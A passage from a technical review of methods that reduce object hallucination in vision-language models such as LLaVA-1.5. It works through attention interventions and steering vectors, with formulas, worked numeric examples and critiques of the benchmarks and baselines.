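With $\gamma=1.1$, a word that scores 5 both with and without the image keeps its score, while a word that scores 5 with the image and 7 without it drops to 4.8. This is a form of contrastive decoding, which penalises words that the model would favour even without the image. It requires an extra pass at every step. PAI's published results therefore include the effect of contrastive decoding as well as that of the attention change.

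The useful range of $\alpha$ is narrow. At $\alpha=0.4$, 42.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 46.2% for the unmodified model. The share fell to 24.6% at 0.5 and 7.8% at 0.6, but by 0.6 the F1 score for object mentions had fallen from 75.9 to 62.6. At 0.7 the output was so degraded that Liu and colleagues stopped the test. The exponential in the softmax helps explain why small changes in $\alpha$ have such large effects. For a logit of 10, raising $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the multiplier on the token's odds from about 55 to about 400. On a separate set of harder questions, PAI did not noticeably improve performance on comparisons or spatial relations.

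Jiang and colleagues also raise the image logits, but take the size of the increase from all heads in the layer:

$$s^{(l,h)}_{t,i}\leftarrow s^{(l,h)}_{t,i}+\frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}\big|s^{(l,h')}_{t,i}\big|$$

They apply this in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with $\alpha=0.5$. The rule is based on their explanation of hallucination, which is that when the model produces a hallucinated word, these layers draw too little on the image and their heads attend to different objects. A patch that many heads favour should get a larger increase than one that only one head favours. However, the absolute value is again a problem, because a patch with a logit of −6 in every head gets an increase of 3, while one with a logit of 4 in every head gets only 2.

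Jiang and colleagues compared this rule with PAI's attention change alone, applied to the same layers. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 25.0% of captions contained a hallucination under their rule and 26.6% under PAI's. With Shikra, the figures were 23.8% and 45.8%. Averaging over heads may well help, but the two rules also add different amounts to the logits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

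### Taking attention from sinks

Neither rule distinguishes useful image tokens from sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, identify sinks by a peculiarity of their hidden states. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, entries 1,415 and 2,533 take extreme values in sink tokens, both in the image and in the text. For a hidden state $x$ with $N$ entries, they compute

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}x_k^2}}$$

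and call the token a sink if $\phi(x)\ge20$. When they blocked attention from the text to the image sinks, the model performed about as well as before. Blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a large drop.

They treat the weight on sinks as a spare budget for an image that otherwise gets too little attention. Their method has two steps:

1. Select heads that attend to the image. A head must give the image at least 0.2 of its attention, and a minimum share $\rho$ of that must fall on image tokens that are not sinks. They set $\rho$ to 0.5 for hallucination tests and to 0.8 or 0.9 for other tasks.
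2. In those heads, take 60% of the weight on every sink, including text sinks such as the first token. Divide it among the other image tokens in proportion to their current weights.

Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the first token, 0.10 to image sinks, 0.30 to other image tokens and 0.10 to ordinary text. Three-quarters of its image attention falls outside the sinks, so the head passes the threshold $\rho=0.5$. The first token and the image sinks together hold 0.60, so the budget is 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36, which raises the other image tokens from 0.30 to 0.66. Ordinary text keeps its 0.10, whereas adding a constant to the image logits would reduce it.

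Selecting which heads to change was essential. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. One possible reason is that sink tokens contribute very little to the hidden state, so a head that attends mainly to a sink has almost no effect. Moving its attention to other tokens gives it an effect, whether or not that effect is useful. With selection, the gains on hallucination tests were modest. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a hallucinated object fell from 45.0% to 43.2%, and F1 on POPE rose from 85.9 to 86.5.

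SPIN, which Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, weakens whole heads instead of moving attention within them. For each text token, it ranks the heads of a layer by image attention, keeps the outputs of the top $K$ and scales down the rest:

$$o^{(h)}\leftarrow g_h\,o^{(h)},\qquad g_h=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h \text{ is among the top } K\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad 0\le r<1$$

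The assumption is that heads attending little to the image pass on language priors. Ranking heads by total image attention can mislead, because a head that attends mostly to an image sink will rank high. Kang and colleagues' selection test addresses this problem.

VisFlow adjusts attention at the level of both tokens and heads. In *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, Tang, Zhuang and colleagues attribute hallucination to attention to uninformative patches, which arises partly from how the model encodes position, and to heads that attend too much to system tokens or recent text. They measure how much attention each image token receives from the other image tokens. Tokens above one-twentieth of the highest value count as salient, and those above half of it count as sinks. VisFlow multiplies the text's attention to salient tokens and rescales the weights. It also reduces attention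 to system tokens and earlier text in heads where these dominate.

VisFlow treats sinks differently depending on the test. For captions, it multiplies their weight by 0.4, which fits Kang and colleagues' view that sinks are uninformative. For POPE, it multiplies their weight by 20, equivalent to adding 3 to the logit. Tang and colleagues argue that sinks summarise the whole image, which may help with yes/no questions but not with detailed descriptions. This is plausible, but because the setting reverses between benchmarks, users have little guidance on what to choose for other tasks.

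The POPE results also depend on an unusually weak baseline. VisFlow raised the F1 score of LLaVA-1.5 from 81.5 to 89.6 on the random setting, from 76.5 to 87.1 on popular and from 73.5 to 84.4 on adversarial. The 7B model usually scores 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 with no intervention. Against those scores, the gains are only about 2.3, 1.0 and 0.2 points.

### Where the attention should go

All these methods favour the image. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) argues that models can hallucinate when they focus too much on either the text or the image, and proposes balancing the two. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) directly tested where the attention goes. They divided the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B into system tokens (everything before the image, including the first token), image tokens and the user's question. Earlier studies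 they cite found that system tokens often receive more than 70% of all attention.

Their main intervention takes all attention away from a source $s$ and shares it between the other two parts in proportion to what they already have:

$$\alpha_s'=0,\qquad \alpha_r'=\alpha_r+\alpha_s\frac{\alpha_r}{\sum_{r'\neq s}\alpha_{r'}}$$

Here $\alpha_r$ is the total attention on part $r$. If the system tokens start with 70% of the attention, the image with 20% and the question with 10%, the image ends up with 67% and the question with 33%. Both grow by a factor of 3.3, so the ratio between them does not change.

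Chan and colleagues applied this in the last eight layers, 25 to 32, and tested it on six sets of yes/no questions. The questions come in pairs that differ slightly in image or wording, so that "yes" is correct for one and "no" for the other. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each transfer of attention.

| Benchmark | No change | System to image and question | System to image | System to question | Question to image |
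|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 45.6 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 58.0 | 47.2 |
| NaturalBench | 60.2 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| Winoground | 53.4 | 57.9 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 54.9 |
| BEAF | 83.7 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 85.8 |
| MME | 79.0 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 61.3 | 78.2 |

Taking attention from the system tokens helped on five of the six benchmarks. On four of those five, moving it all to the question worked better than moving it to the image, and on BEAF the two were equal. PAI, which raises image attention throughout the model, changed accuracy by less than one point on every benchmark. These results are strong evidence that more image attention is not always the best remedy, at least for yes/no questions.

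When Chan and colleagues removed the attention to system tokens without redistributing it, accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit seems to come from amplifying what the heads take from the other tokens. They also moved all image attention in these layers to the question or the system tokens, and HallusionBench accuracy fell only from 45.6% to 45.5% or 45.4%. By layer 25, the position that produces the answer has apparently already collected most of the visual information it will use.

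Chan and colleagues explain their results by the kind of detail a task requires. In their account, attention to system tokens encourages a coarse summary of the input, which is enough for many MME questions, such as whether a photograph shows a stable, but not for comparing two nearly identical captions. In support, they found that image and text hidden states became less similar after the intervention, but this also happened on MME, where accuracy fell.

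A simpler explanation is that the intervention pushes the model toward answering "no". The next table compares how often the model answers "yes" with how often "yes" is correct. It includes POPE, which Chan and colleagues tested separately.

| Benchmark | Yes is correct (%) | Yes-rate before (%) | Yes-rate after (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 50.0 | 95.4 | 75.4 | +4.5 |
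| SugarCrepe | 50.0 | 92.0 | 85.7 | +5.2 |
| HallusionBench | 42.2 | 89.8 | 59.6 | +7.7 |
| NaturalBench | 50.0 | 85.7 | 66.7 | +5.8 |
| BEAF | 34.1 | 44.7 | 32.6 | +4.7 |
| POPE, adversarial | 50.0 | 57.9 | 45.5 | +2.9 |
| POPE, popular | 50.0 | 52.1 | 42.9 | −0.2 |
| POPE, random | 50.0 | 49.7 | 42.0 | −1.7 |
| MME | 50.0 | 42.3 | 29.0 | −6.2 |

The yes-rate fell in every case. Accuracy rose where the model had been answering "yes" far too often and fell elsewhere. On the adversarial setting of POPE, these figures imply that the share of absent objects the model wrongly confirmed fell from 26% to about 10%, while the share of present objects it failed to confirm rose from 10% to 19%.

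Other results fit this explanation. On NaturalBench questions that offer options A and B, the intervention raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. In one example, when asked whether an image of strawberries on a pizza shows a normal scene, the model switched from "yes" to "no", although its explanation called the picture unusual both times. The missing control would be easy to run. It would subtract a constant from the original model's score for "yes" until that model says "yes" as often as the modified one, then compare their accuracy. If the attention change still does better, it has improved more than the model's threshold for saying "yes".

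Even after the intervention, the model answered both questions correctly for only 19.5% of Winoground pairs, up from 7.4%. Random guessing on each question would give 25%. The benefit was also weaker in some other models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B behaved much like LLaVA-1.5-7B, but LLaVA-1.5-13B showed no consistent gain from the proportional version, and Qwen2-VL-7B never gained more than 0.5%.

Kang and colleagues had found nearly the opposite about where the attention should go. When they moved attention from sinks to text alone, F1 on POPE fell from 85.9 to 70.3. Their method changes selected heads in every layer but the last, while Chan and colleagues changed all heads in the last eight layers. Because the methods differ so much, the two results do not directly contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that spare attention should go to the text or to the image.

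### Changing what the first token contains

Instead of taking attention away from the first token, one can put something useful in it. Normally the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same for every image and question. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, lift this restriction for the first token alone, in one layer, while the model reads the prompt. The token's attention output becomes a weighted average over the whole prompt:

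$$o_0=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}a_{0,j}\,v_j\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad o_0=v_0$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. Later tokens already attend heavily to the first one, so they can then read this summary throughout the answer. The change adds no computation during decoding. It also weakened the first token's role as an attention sink and shifted attention toward other tokens in the prompt.

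So far, the method seems to help more with reasoning than with object hallucination. When Qwen3-VL-8B was told to reason step by step, the method raised its score from 65.9% to 68.1% on M3CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about images. On POPE, which tests for object hallucination, its score rose from 88.1% to 89.3%, but it already scored 89.2% when answering directly. Gemma-3-4B scored 82.8% on POPE with the method and 83.9% when answering directly. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier method, OutRo, gained little from lifting the same restriction alone in tests with video and sound.

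### Attention to the text already written

Raising image attention can also make captions repetitive. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this in *AdaIAT* to the loss of attention to text the model has already written. They measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number. This ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.50 in LLaVA-1.5-7B captions under both PAI and Jiang and colleagues' rule, but barely changed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

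Zhong and colleagues therefore raise attention to the generated text instead. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 10,000 images, which gave 22,015 words for real objects and 9,473 for hallucinated ones. In layers 5 to 18, real words gave each earlier word of the caption about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much attention as hallucinated words did. AdaIAT uses these averages in two ways. It acts in a layer only when attention per generated token is below the midpoint between the averages for real and hallucinated words. It then changes the weight of each generated token $i$:

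$$a^{(l,h)}_{t,i}\leftarrow a^{(l,h)}_{t,i}\big(1+\alpha M^{(l,h)}\big),\qquad M^{(l,h)}=\frac{\text{average attention per token for real words}}{\text{average attention per token for hallucinated words}}$$

and rescales all weights to sum to one. With their setting of $\alpha=6$ and a ratio of 1.5, a token's weight grows tenfold before rescaling. In their test, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 49.0% to 31.4%. F1 for object mentions rose from 77.9 to 79.4 and variety stayed at 0.60, so the improvement did not come from naming fewer objects or repeating them.

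This seems to contradict *PAS*, whose Prelim Attention Score, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, treats attention to the generated text as a warning sign. The score averages over heads in the first layer and adds up the attention on all $n$ tokens written so far:

$$\text{PAS}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a^{(h)}_{t,j}$$

The score is a total, however, while Zhong and colleagues use an average per token. An invented example shows how both findings can be true of the same words:

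| | Real word | Hallucinated word |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens already written | 20 | 100 |
| Total attention on them | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Attention per token | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |

The hallucinated word gives the earlier text more attention in total but less per token because it comes later. Hallucinated words also tend to come late in real captions, and neither of the two main comparisons holds position constant. At a fixed position, the total is $n$ times the average, so the two measures would have to agree within each layer. Repeating both measurements at matched positions would show which claim, if either, holds.

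The score's own tests suggest that position matters a great deal. In the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, low attention to the generated text detects hallucinations with an AUROC of 84.2%. Low attention to the image reaches 84.1%, to the instruction 83.9% and to the first token 83.1%. All four would give similar results if they mostly reflected how much text the model had already written. In Shikra, however, attention to the generated text does clearly better than attention to the image, at 84.5% against 77.0%.

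The same paper has more direct evidence that some words depend too little on the image. The researchers kept the text before an object word, replaced the image with others, and measured how the word's logit changed. Words whose logits stayed about as high with other images were more often hallucinated, with an AUROC of 76.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is consistent with the text inertia Liu and colleagues describe, although position may partly explain it too.

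Even a perfect warning sign for hallucinations would not settle whether to raise or lower the attention. AdaIAT reduces hallucinations by raising attention to the text, which the Prelim Attention Score uses as a warning sign, so high attention to the text is probably not what causes most of these errors. The difference between a warning sign and a cause matters for the practical uses that Clark (2026) reports in *Seeing Or Guessing?*, such as reliability checks in medical imaging. The score is zero for the first word of any answer and tends to rise as the text gets longer, so a fixed threshold could flag correct statements near the end of a long report and miss errors near the beginning.

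### Practical advantages

Attention interventions are among the easiest changes to try. Unlike most steering methods, PAI and the rule from Jiang and colleagues need no contrasting examples, only the positions of the image tokens, a range of layers and a strength. AdaIAT is an exception because it relies on thousands of labelled object words.

The change is also easy to inspect. Each edited number belongs to a known head and pair of tokens, so one can record the weights before and after, check that they sum to one, and see which patches gained weight. When a constant is added to the image logits, the odds formula gives the new image attention exactly. Many standard implementations accept such a constant through the attention mask. Rules that depend on the logits or weights are harder to combine with fast attention code, which never stores the full table of weights.

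Inspecting the attention weights shows where the attention went, but not how much each token contributed. Kang and colleagues therefore also measure the size of the vector that each token adds to the hidden state, $\lVert a_{t,i}\,v_i W_O\rVert$, where $W_O$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to the head. Recording both the attention weight and this size for every edited token shows whether an intervention brought in more visual information or only moved attention between tokens that add almost nothing.

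## Building a steering vector from hidden states

Computing a steering vector takes little more than subtraction and averaging. Choosing which two conditions to contrast, such as with and without the image, is harder because the vector reflects every difference between them, including unintended ones.

### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. Choose pairs of inputs that differ in one respect.
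2. Run the model on both and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, often that of the last token.
3. Subtract the state under the unwanted condition from the state under the wanted one.
4. Average the differences over all pairs, or take their main component.
5. Multiply the result by the steering strength and add it to the hidden state at each step of generation.

Hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 entries, but invented states with two entries are enough to show the calculation:

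| | With the image | Without the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Second example | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Mean | (2.5, 1.5) | (1, 2) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The mean difference has a length of 1.58. Dividing it by this length gives the unit vector (0.95, −0.32). With a steering strength of 2, a hidden state of (1, 2) becomes

$$(1,\,2)+2\times(0.949,\,-0.316)\approx(2.90,\,1.37)$$

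Some methods skip the division. A strength of 2 would then move the same state to (4, 1), so strengths from different papers are comparable only if the papers scale their vectors in the same way.

Taking the main component is harder to get right than averaging. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences vary most, and it normally subtracts their mean first. In the example, that leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the main component is (0.71, 0.71), which is 63 degrees from the mean difference. It reflects how the examples differ from one another and misses most of the shift they share. Without the subtraction, the main component is (0.97, −0.23), only 5 degrees from the mean. If a paper mentions PCA but not whether it subtracted the mean, readers can't tell which direction it used. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so one has to check that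 it points toward the wanted condition.

How the examples are paired affects the main component of the differences but not their mean. Swapping the pairs gives differences of (2, −2) and (1, 1). Their mean is still (1.5, −0.5), but the main component around that mean is now (0.32, −0.95).

### What each method contrasts

One option is to contrast an intact image with damaged copies. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, found that about 15% of the vision encoder's features change a great deal when noise is present in the image. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, although noise alone increased it. Their method, VTI, stores the effect of such averaging as a vector. For an image $v$ with $m$ randomly masked copies $C_i(v)$, it computes

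$$\Delta_{\text{vision}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}h\big(C_i(v)\big)-h(v)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state in the vision encoder. VTI takes the main component of these differences over 50 example images and adds it in every encoder layer for each new image. The vector points from the intact image toward the average of the masked copies. Its purpose is to smooth out unstable features, not to amplify what the image contains. The paper describes masking "a few patches" but gives a mask ratio of 0.99, so it is unclear how much of the image the copies still show.

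VTI also builds a vector for the language model by contrasting correct captions with versions to which a GPT model has added hallucinations, using the real image in both cases. Together, the two vectors lowered CHAIR-s for LLaVA-1.5 from 51.0 to 35.8. Object recall rose from 75.2 to 76.8, while the average caption length fell from 102 to 94.

VISTA, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, compares the prompt with and without its image tokens. For each layer $l$,

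$$v^l=h^l(\text{system, image, question})-h^l(\text{system, question})$$

$$\tilde h^l=h^l+\lambda v^l,\qquad h^l\leftarrow\tilde h^l\,\frac{\lVert h^l\rVert}{\lVert\tilde h^l\rVert}$$

The states in the first line come from the last token of the prompt. VISTA computes a new vector for every image, which preserves details that an average over images would lose. The last step restores the hidden state's original length, so steering changes only its direction. In the two-dimensional example, this step would shrink (2.90, 1.37) to (2.02, 0.95), which has the same length as (1, 2).

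VISTA lowered CHAIR-s for LLaVA-1.5 from 46.4 to 20.4, compared with 22.8 for PAI in the same test. VISTA's result includes a second step, which mixes the final word scores with scores read from the five layers before the last. That step alone appears to lower CHAIR-s only to 42.8, so most of the improvement probably comes from the vector.

Besides taking away visual evidence, removing the image shortens LLaVA's prompt by 576 tokens and leaves a request to describe an image that is not there. The difference between the hidden states with and without the image may therefore partly encode whether there is an image at all, which is the same for every picture.

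A third contrast comes from the model's own mistakes. Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, had the model describe 1,000 MSCOCO images and checked each sentence for objects missing from the image's labels. Their vector is the mean hidden state of tokens in sentences without such objects minus the mean for tokens in sentences with them. (The printed formula has the labels the wrong way round, which would steer toward hallucination.)

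Labelling whole sentences weakens the contrast between hallucinated and accurate text. If a sentence mentions a real cat, a real couch and an invented remote control, the words for the cat and the couch also count as hallucinated. Hallucinations cluster late in captions, so the vector probably also points partly from late text toward early text. Su and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups of hidden states apart, and it was right 82.5% of the time in the middle layers. Tokens from the same sentence may have been in both the training and the test set, which would make the groups look easier to separate than they are.

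At each step, their method runs the model twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and combines the word scores by contrastive decoding, as PAI does with and without the image:

$$z=(1+\alpha)\,z_{+}-\alpha\,z_{-}$$

Contrasting the two runs amplifies the vector's effect on the scores, so weaker steering is enough. On MSCOCO questions from POPE, the vector alone raised accuracy by up to 1.8 points, and combining it with the contrast raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The vector alone helped less on questions about two other image collections, where a strength of 0.5 lowered accuracy by at least about 3 points.

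| Method | Steers toward | Steers away from | Vector | CHAIR-s before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, image part only | Average of masked copies | Intact image | Fixed | 51.0 → 43.2 |
| VTI, text part only | Correct captions | Captions with added hallucinations | Fixed | 51.0 → 41.0 |
| VISTA | Prompt with the image | Prompt without the image | New for each image | 46.4 → 20.4 |
| Activation Steering Decoding | Sentences without absent objects | Sentences with absent objects | Fixed | 51.0 → 40.0 |

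All four rows are for LLaVA-1.5, but the figures can't be used to rank the methods because the captions were generated differently. VTI's tests used beam search, which tracks several candidate captions at once, and VISTA's figures come from always choosing the most probable next word.

### When one average is not enough

A fixed vector works best when most inputs need a similar shift. Suppose half the inputs need a shift of (2, 1) and the other half need (−2, 1). The mean is (0, 1), which omits the larger component of both shifts.

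Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, build several vectors and retrieve one for each question. They sort questions from two benchmarks into four clusters by meaning. For each question, they run the model once with the correct answer attached and once with a wrong one, and record the output of every attention head at the last token. The average difference between the two outputs in a cluster, after PCA to remove noise, is that cluster's "truthfulness" vector. A separate language model embeds each new question, and the method uses the vector from the cluster whose questions are most similar.

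They add a second vector for visual perception, which is the same for all inputs. One side of this contrast is a clean image with a sentence naming objects that a detector found in it. The other is a noisy image with a sentence naming objects that are absent. Image quality and the truth of the text change together, so the vector cannot isolate either. The method then changes the output of each head:

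$$o^{(l,h)}\leftarrow o^{(l,h)}+\alpha\,M_f^{(l,h)}D_f^{(l,h)}+\beta\,M_v^{(l,h)}D_v^{(l,h)}$$

Here $D_f$ is the retrieved truthfulness vector and $D_v$ is the perception vector. Each mask $M$ is 1 for the $K$ heads with the largest differences and 0 for the others. In LLaVA-1.5, the truthfulness differences were largest in layer 30 and the perception differences in layer 31.

The four clusters occupy separate regions in a plot of the differences, which Yin and colleagues take as evidence that each kind of content needs its own vector. But the clusters might differ because the attached answers are letters in one benchmark, which is multiple-choice, and "yes" or "no" in the other. Applying each cluster's vector to questions from another cluster would show how much the match in meaning contributes.

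The benefit of retrieval over a fixed vector looks small on POPE. In the retrieval paper's tests on MSCOCO images, retrieval raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 score from 79.7 to 86.8, while VTI's fixed vector reached 85.9. The starting score is unusually low, as in VisFlow's tests, since LLaVA-1.5 usually averages about 85.9 on POPE with no intervention. On four hallucination-related parts of the MME benchmark, retrieval raised the total score from 565 to 660 out of 800.

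In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) produce a different vector for every input. For each training example, they write contrasting prompts suited to it and record the resulting shift in hidden states. They can't write such prompts in advance for unknown inputs, so they train a small added network to predict the shift from the input. They report fewer hallucinations than with fixed vectors, including the usual mean-difference vector. The main model stays unchanged, but the method requires training the added network.

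Other results suggest that a single vector can still work if it is well chosen. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) select one informative example and adjust the entries of a vector until the model's output on that example meets their objective, rather than subtracting recorded states. They then apply the vector at one layer for all inputs. They found that such vectors carry over between tasks that share the same intent. An average may therefore perform poorly because it mixes in irrelevant differences, and not only because inputs need different shifts.

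The newest methods also vary steering within an answer. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* recomputes the vector for each token and layer, and *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) adjusts steering according to how sensitive each token is to the image.

### Length and wording in the vector

Suppose the first entry in the two-dimensional example tracked visual evidence and the second tracked the tendency to keep writing. The vector (1.5, −0.5) would strengthen the first and weaken the second, and a higher steering strength would increase both effects in the same proportion. Researchers call this entanglement. Both effects improve the CHAIR-s score, the second because a shorter caption has fewer chances to mention something absent from the image.

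In *Beyond Visual Enhancement* (2026), strong fixed steering toward the image lowered CHAIR-s to 39.0 but cut responses to about 200 tokens. Varying the strength with the model's own tendency to attend to the image gave a CHAIR-s of 40.2 with 292 tokens, so most of the shortening was evidently not needed to reduce hallucinations.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, measured entanglement directly. They studied VTI and Nullu, a method that removes hallucination-related directions from the model. Increasing the strength of VTI made captions steadily shorter. To see why, they fed the same text to the steered and unsteered models and compared the score of the token that ends a caption with that of its strongest competitor:

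$$\text{margin}_t=\max_{y\neq\text{end}}z_t(y)-z_t(\text{end})$$

If the best word scores 9 and the end token scores 6, the margin is 3, and the model is about 20 times as likely to choose the word as to stop. At a margin of 1, it is less than three times as likely. VTI lowered the margin throughout the captions. Feeding both versions the same text matters, since the steered model might otherwise stop earlier only because it had written something different.

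Nullu left caption length almost unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues ranked words by frequency and found that the model used rare words more and common words less with Nullu than without it. A method can therefore pass a check on caption length and still change how the model writes.

They blame random damage to the image, which changes many things in the hidden states besides those related to hallucination. Their method, MESA, learns a more specific kind of damage:

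1. It runs the model on the intact image, on degraded versions (noisy, masked, blurred or cut into shuffled pieces) and on the text alone, and saves the scores for the first word of each answer.
2. It trains a small network to add a bounded disturbance to the image tokens. The disturbance should make the model's probabilities resemble those for the degraded inputs while otherwise keeping them close to the original ones.
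3. It subtracts the disturbed hidden states from the original ones and takes the main component over many images.
4. It adds this vector in every layer while the model writes.

The training objective in step 2 is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_k w_k\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{dist}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{deg}}^{(k)}\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{dist}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{orig}}\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $P_{\text{dist}}$ comes from the disturbed image tokens, $P_{\text{deg}}^{(k)}$ from the $k$-th degraded input and $P_{\text{orig}}$ from the intact image. The weights $w_k$ favour degradations that change the model's predictions most. The first term uses only the 50 most probable words. The second leaves out the top few, on the assumption that hallucinations appear among them, so those are free to change.

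| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR-s | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 48.8 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| MESA trained with the first term only | 46.4 | 79.3 | 104.4 |
| MESA trained with the second term only | 41.6 | 75.6 | 93.8 |

MESA gives the best balance, and it kept the end-token margin and word frequencies close to those of the original model. The last two rows cast some doubt on the explanation. The second term contains no hallucination target and only keeps the model's predictions similar to the original ones. A vector trained on that term alone still lowered CHAIR-s by 7 points, while one trained on the hallucination target alone lowered it by only 2. The direction that reduces hallucination may have less to do with the imitated errors than the explanation implies. Another weakness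 is that training uses only the first word of an answer, which in a caption is often "The".

VTI's own results also show less shortening than this comparison, with a caption length of 94 and higher recall. Liu, Ye and colleagues had tuned the steering strengths to keep caption lengths similar. The observed entanglement therefore depends on the strength as well as the vector.

### When less reliance on the image helps

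All these methods assume that the model should rely more on visual evidence, or at least on a more stable version of it. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, tested this assumption by steering four models in both directions. They argue that the image competes with both the text in the prompt and the knowledge the model acquired in training, and they built a vector for each conflict.

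For the conflict with knowledge, they used 51 generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a blue banana. For the conflict with text, they made 110 examples in which the picture shows one thing and the prompt names another. Half of them swap the roles of the two things, so a general preference for one word cancels out. For every example they recorded

$$\text{pref}=z(\text{answer that fits the image})-z(\text{competing answer})$$

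and fitted a linear formula that predicts this preference from the output of a layer's feed-forward network. The coefficients form the steering vector. Positive steering should favour the image and negative steering the competing source. They added the vectors in layers 11 to 14 and measured CHAIR-s:

| Vector and model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image over text: LLaVA-1.5 | broken | 67.8 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
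| Image over text: Shikra | 68.9 | 65.8 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 44.0 |
| Image over text: Qwen-VL | 21.0 | 41.0 | 50.8 | 53.8 | broken |
| Image over text: InstructBLIP | broken | 38.4 | 52.6 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| Image over knowledge: LLaVA-1.5 | 35.4 | 48.2 | 57.6 | 53.0 | broken |
| Image over knowledge: Shikra | 44.6 | 53.6 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| Image over knowledge: Qwen-VL | 49.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 48.2 | 41.8 |
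| Image over knowledge: InstructBLIP | 32.6 | 40.0 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 59.6 |

"Broken" marks settings at which the model stopped producing usable text. For LLaVA-1.5, favouring the image over the text helped a great deal, which fits the neglect hypothesis. But with the other vector, the largest improvement that kept the text usable came from favouring knowledge over the image. Qwen-VL showed the opposite pattern for both vectors. Even if the vectors do not represent exactly what their names suggest, a direction that works for one model may not work for another.

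The LLaVA result may be related to Wang, Yang and colleagues' finding that many hallucinations come from ambiguous regions. General knowledge about what belongs in a scene might correct the model when it misreads a blurry patch, though neither study tests this. The same knowledge could also produce errors from context.

The interpretation depends on whether the vectors control reliance on the image. The linear formula shows that the model's preference can be read from the layer, but not that adding the coefficients changes it. The direct test would be to steer the model on new pictures of blue bananas and count how often it answers "blue". Wu and colleagues instead report the effect on hallucination scores.

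The vectors' names are harder to accept because the best sign in Wu and colleagues' tests depended on the task. For LLaVA-1.5, the best strength of the knowledge vector was −2 for captions and +2 for yes/no questions. For Qwen-VL, the best strength of the text vector was also negative for captions and positive for yes/no questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that yes/no questions need a different balance because they name the object to look for. The vectors might also change caption length and how readily the model answers "yes", which would call for different signs on the two tasks.

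One test controlled for length by cutting all captions to their first 64 tokens. Steering with both vectors at their chosen settings lowered CHAIR-s for LLaVA-1.5 from 43.4 to 30.8, so the improvement for that model does not depend on ending captions early. For Qwen-VL, CHAIR-s fell only from 30.4 to 28.4, versus 50.8 to 38.0 for full captions. Most of the benefit for Qwen-VL therefore comes later in the text, where shorter captions could explain some of it. The table of both steering directions does not include this length check.

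### Visual support or caution

A vector that makes the model better at using the image should affect present and absent objects differently. Let $\Delta_{\text{present}}$ be the change in the log-odds that the model names an object when it is in the image, and $\Delta_{\text{absent}}$ the change when it is not. Then

$$\text{visual support: }\Delta_{\text{present}}>0,\ \Delta_{\text{absent}}<0\qquad\text{caution: }\Delta_{\text{present}}<0,\ \Delta_{\text{absent}}<0$$

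Both patterns can improve CHAIR-s, so one has to look at the present objects separately.

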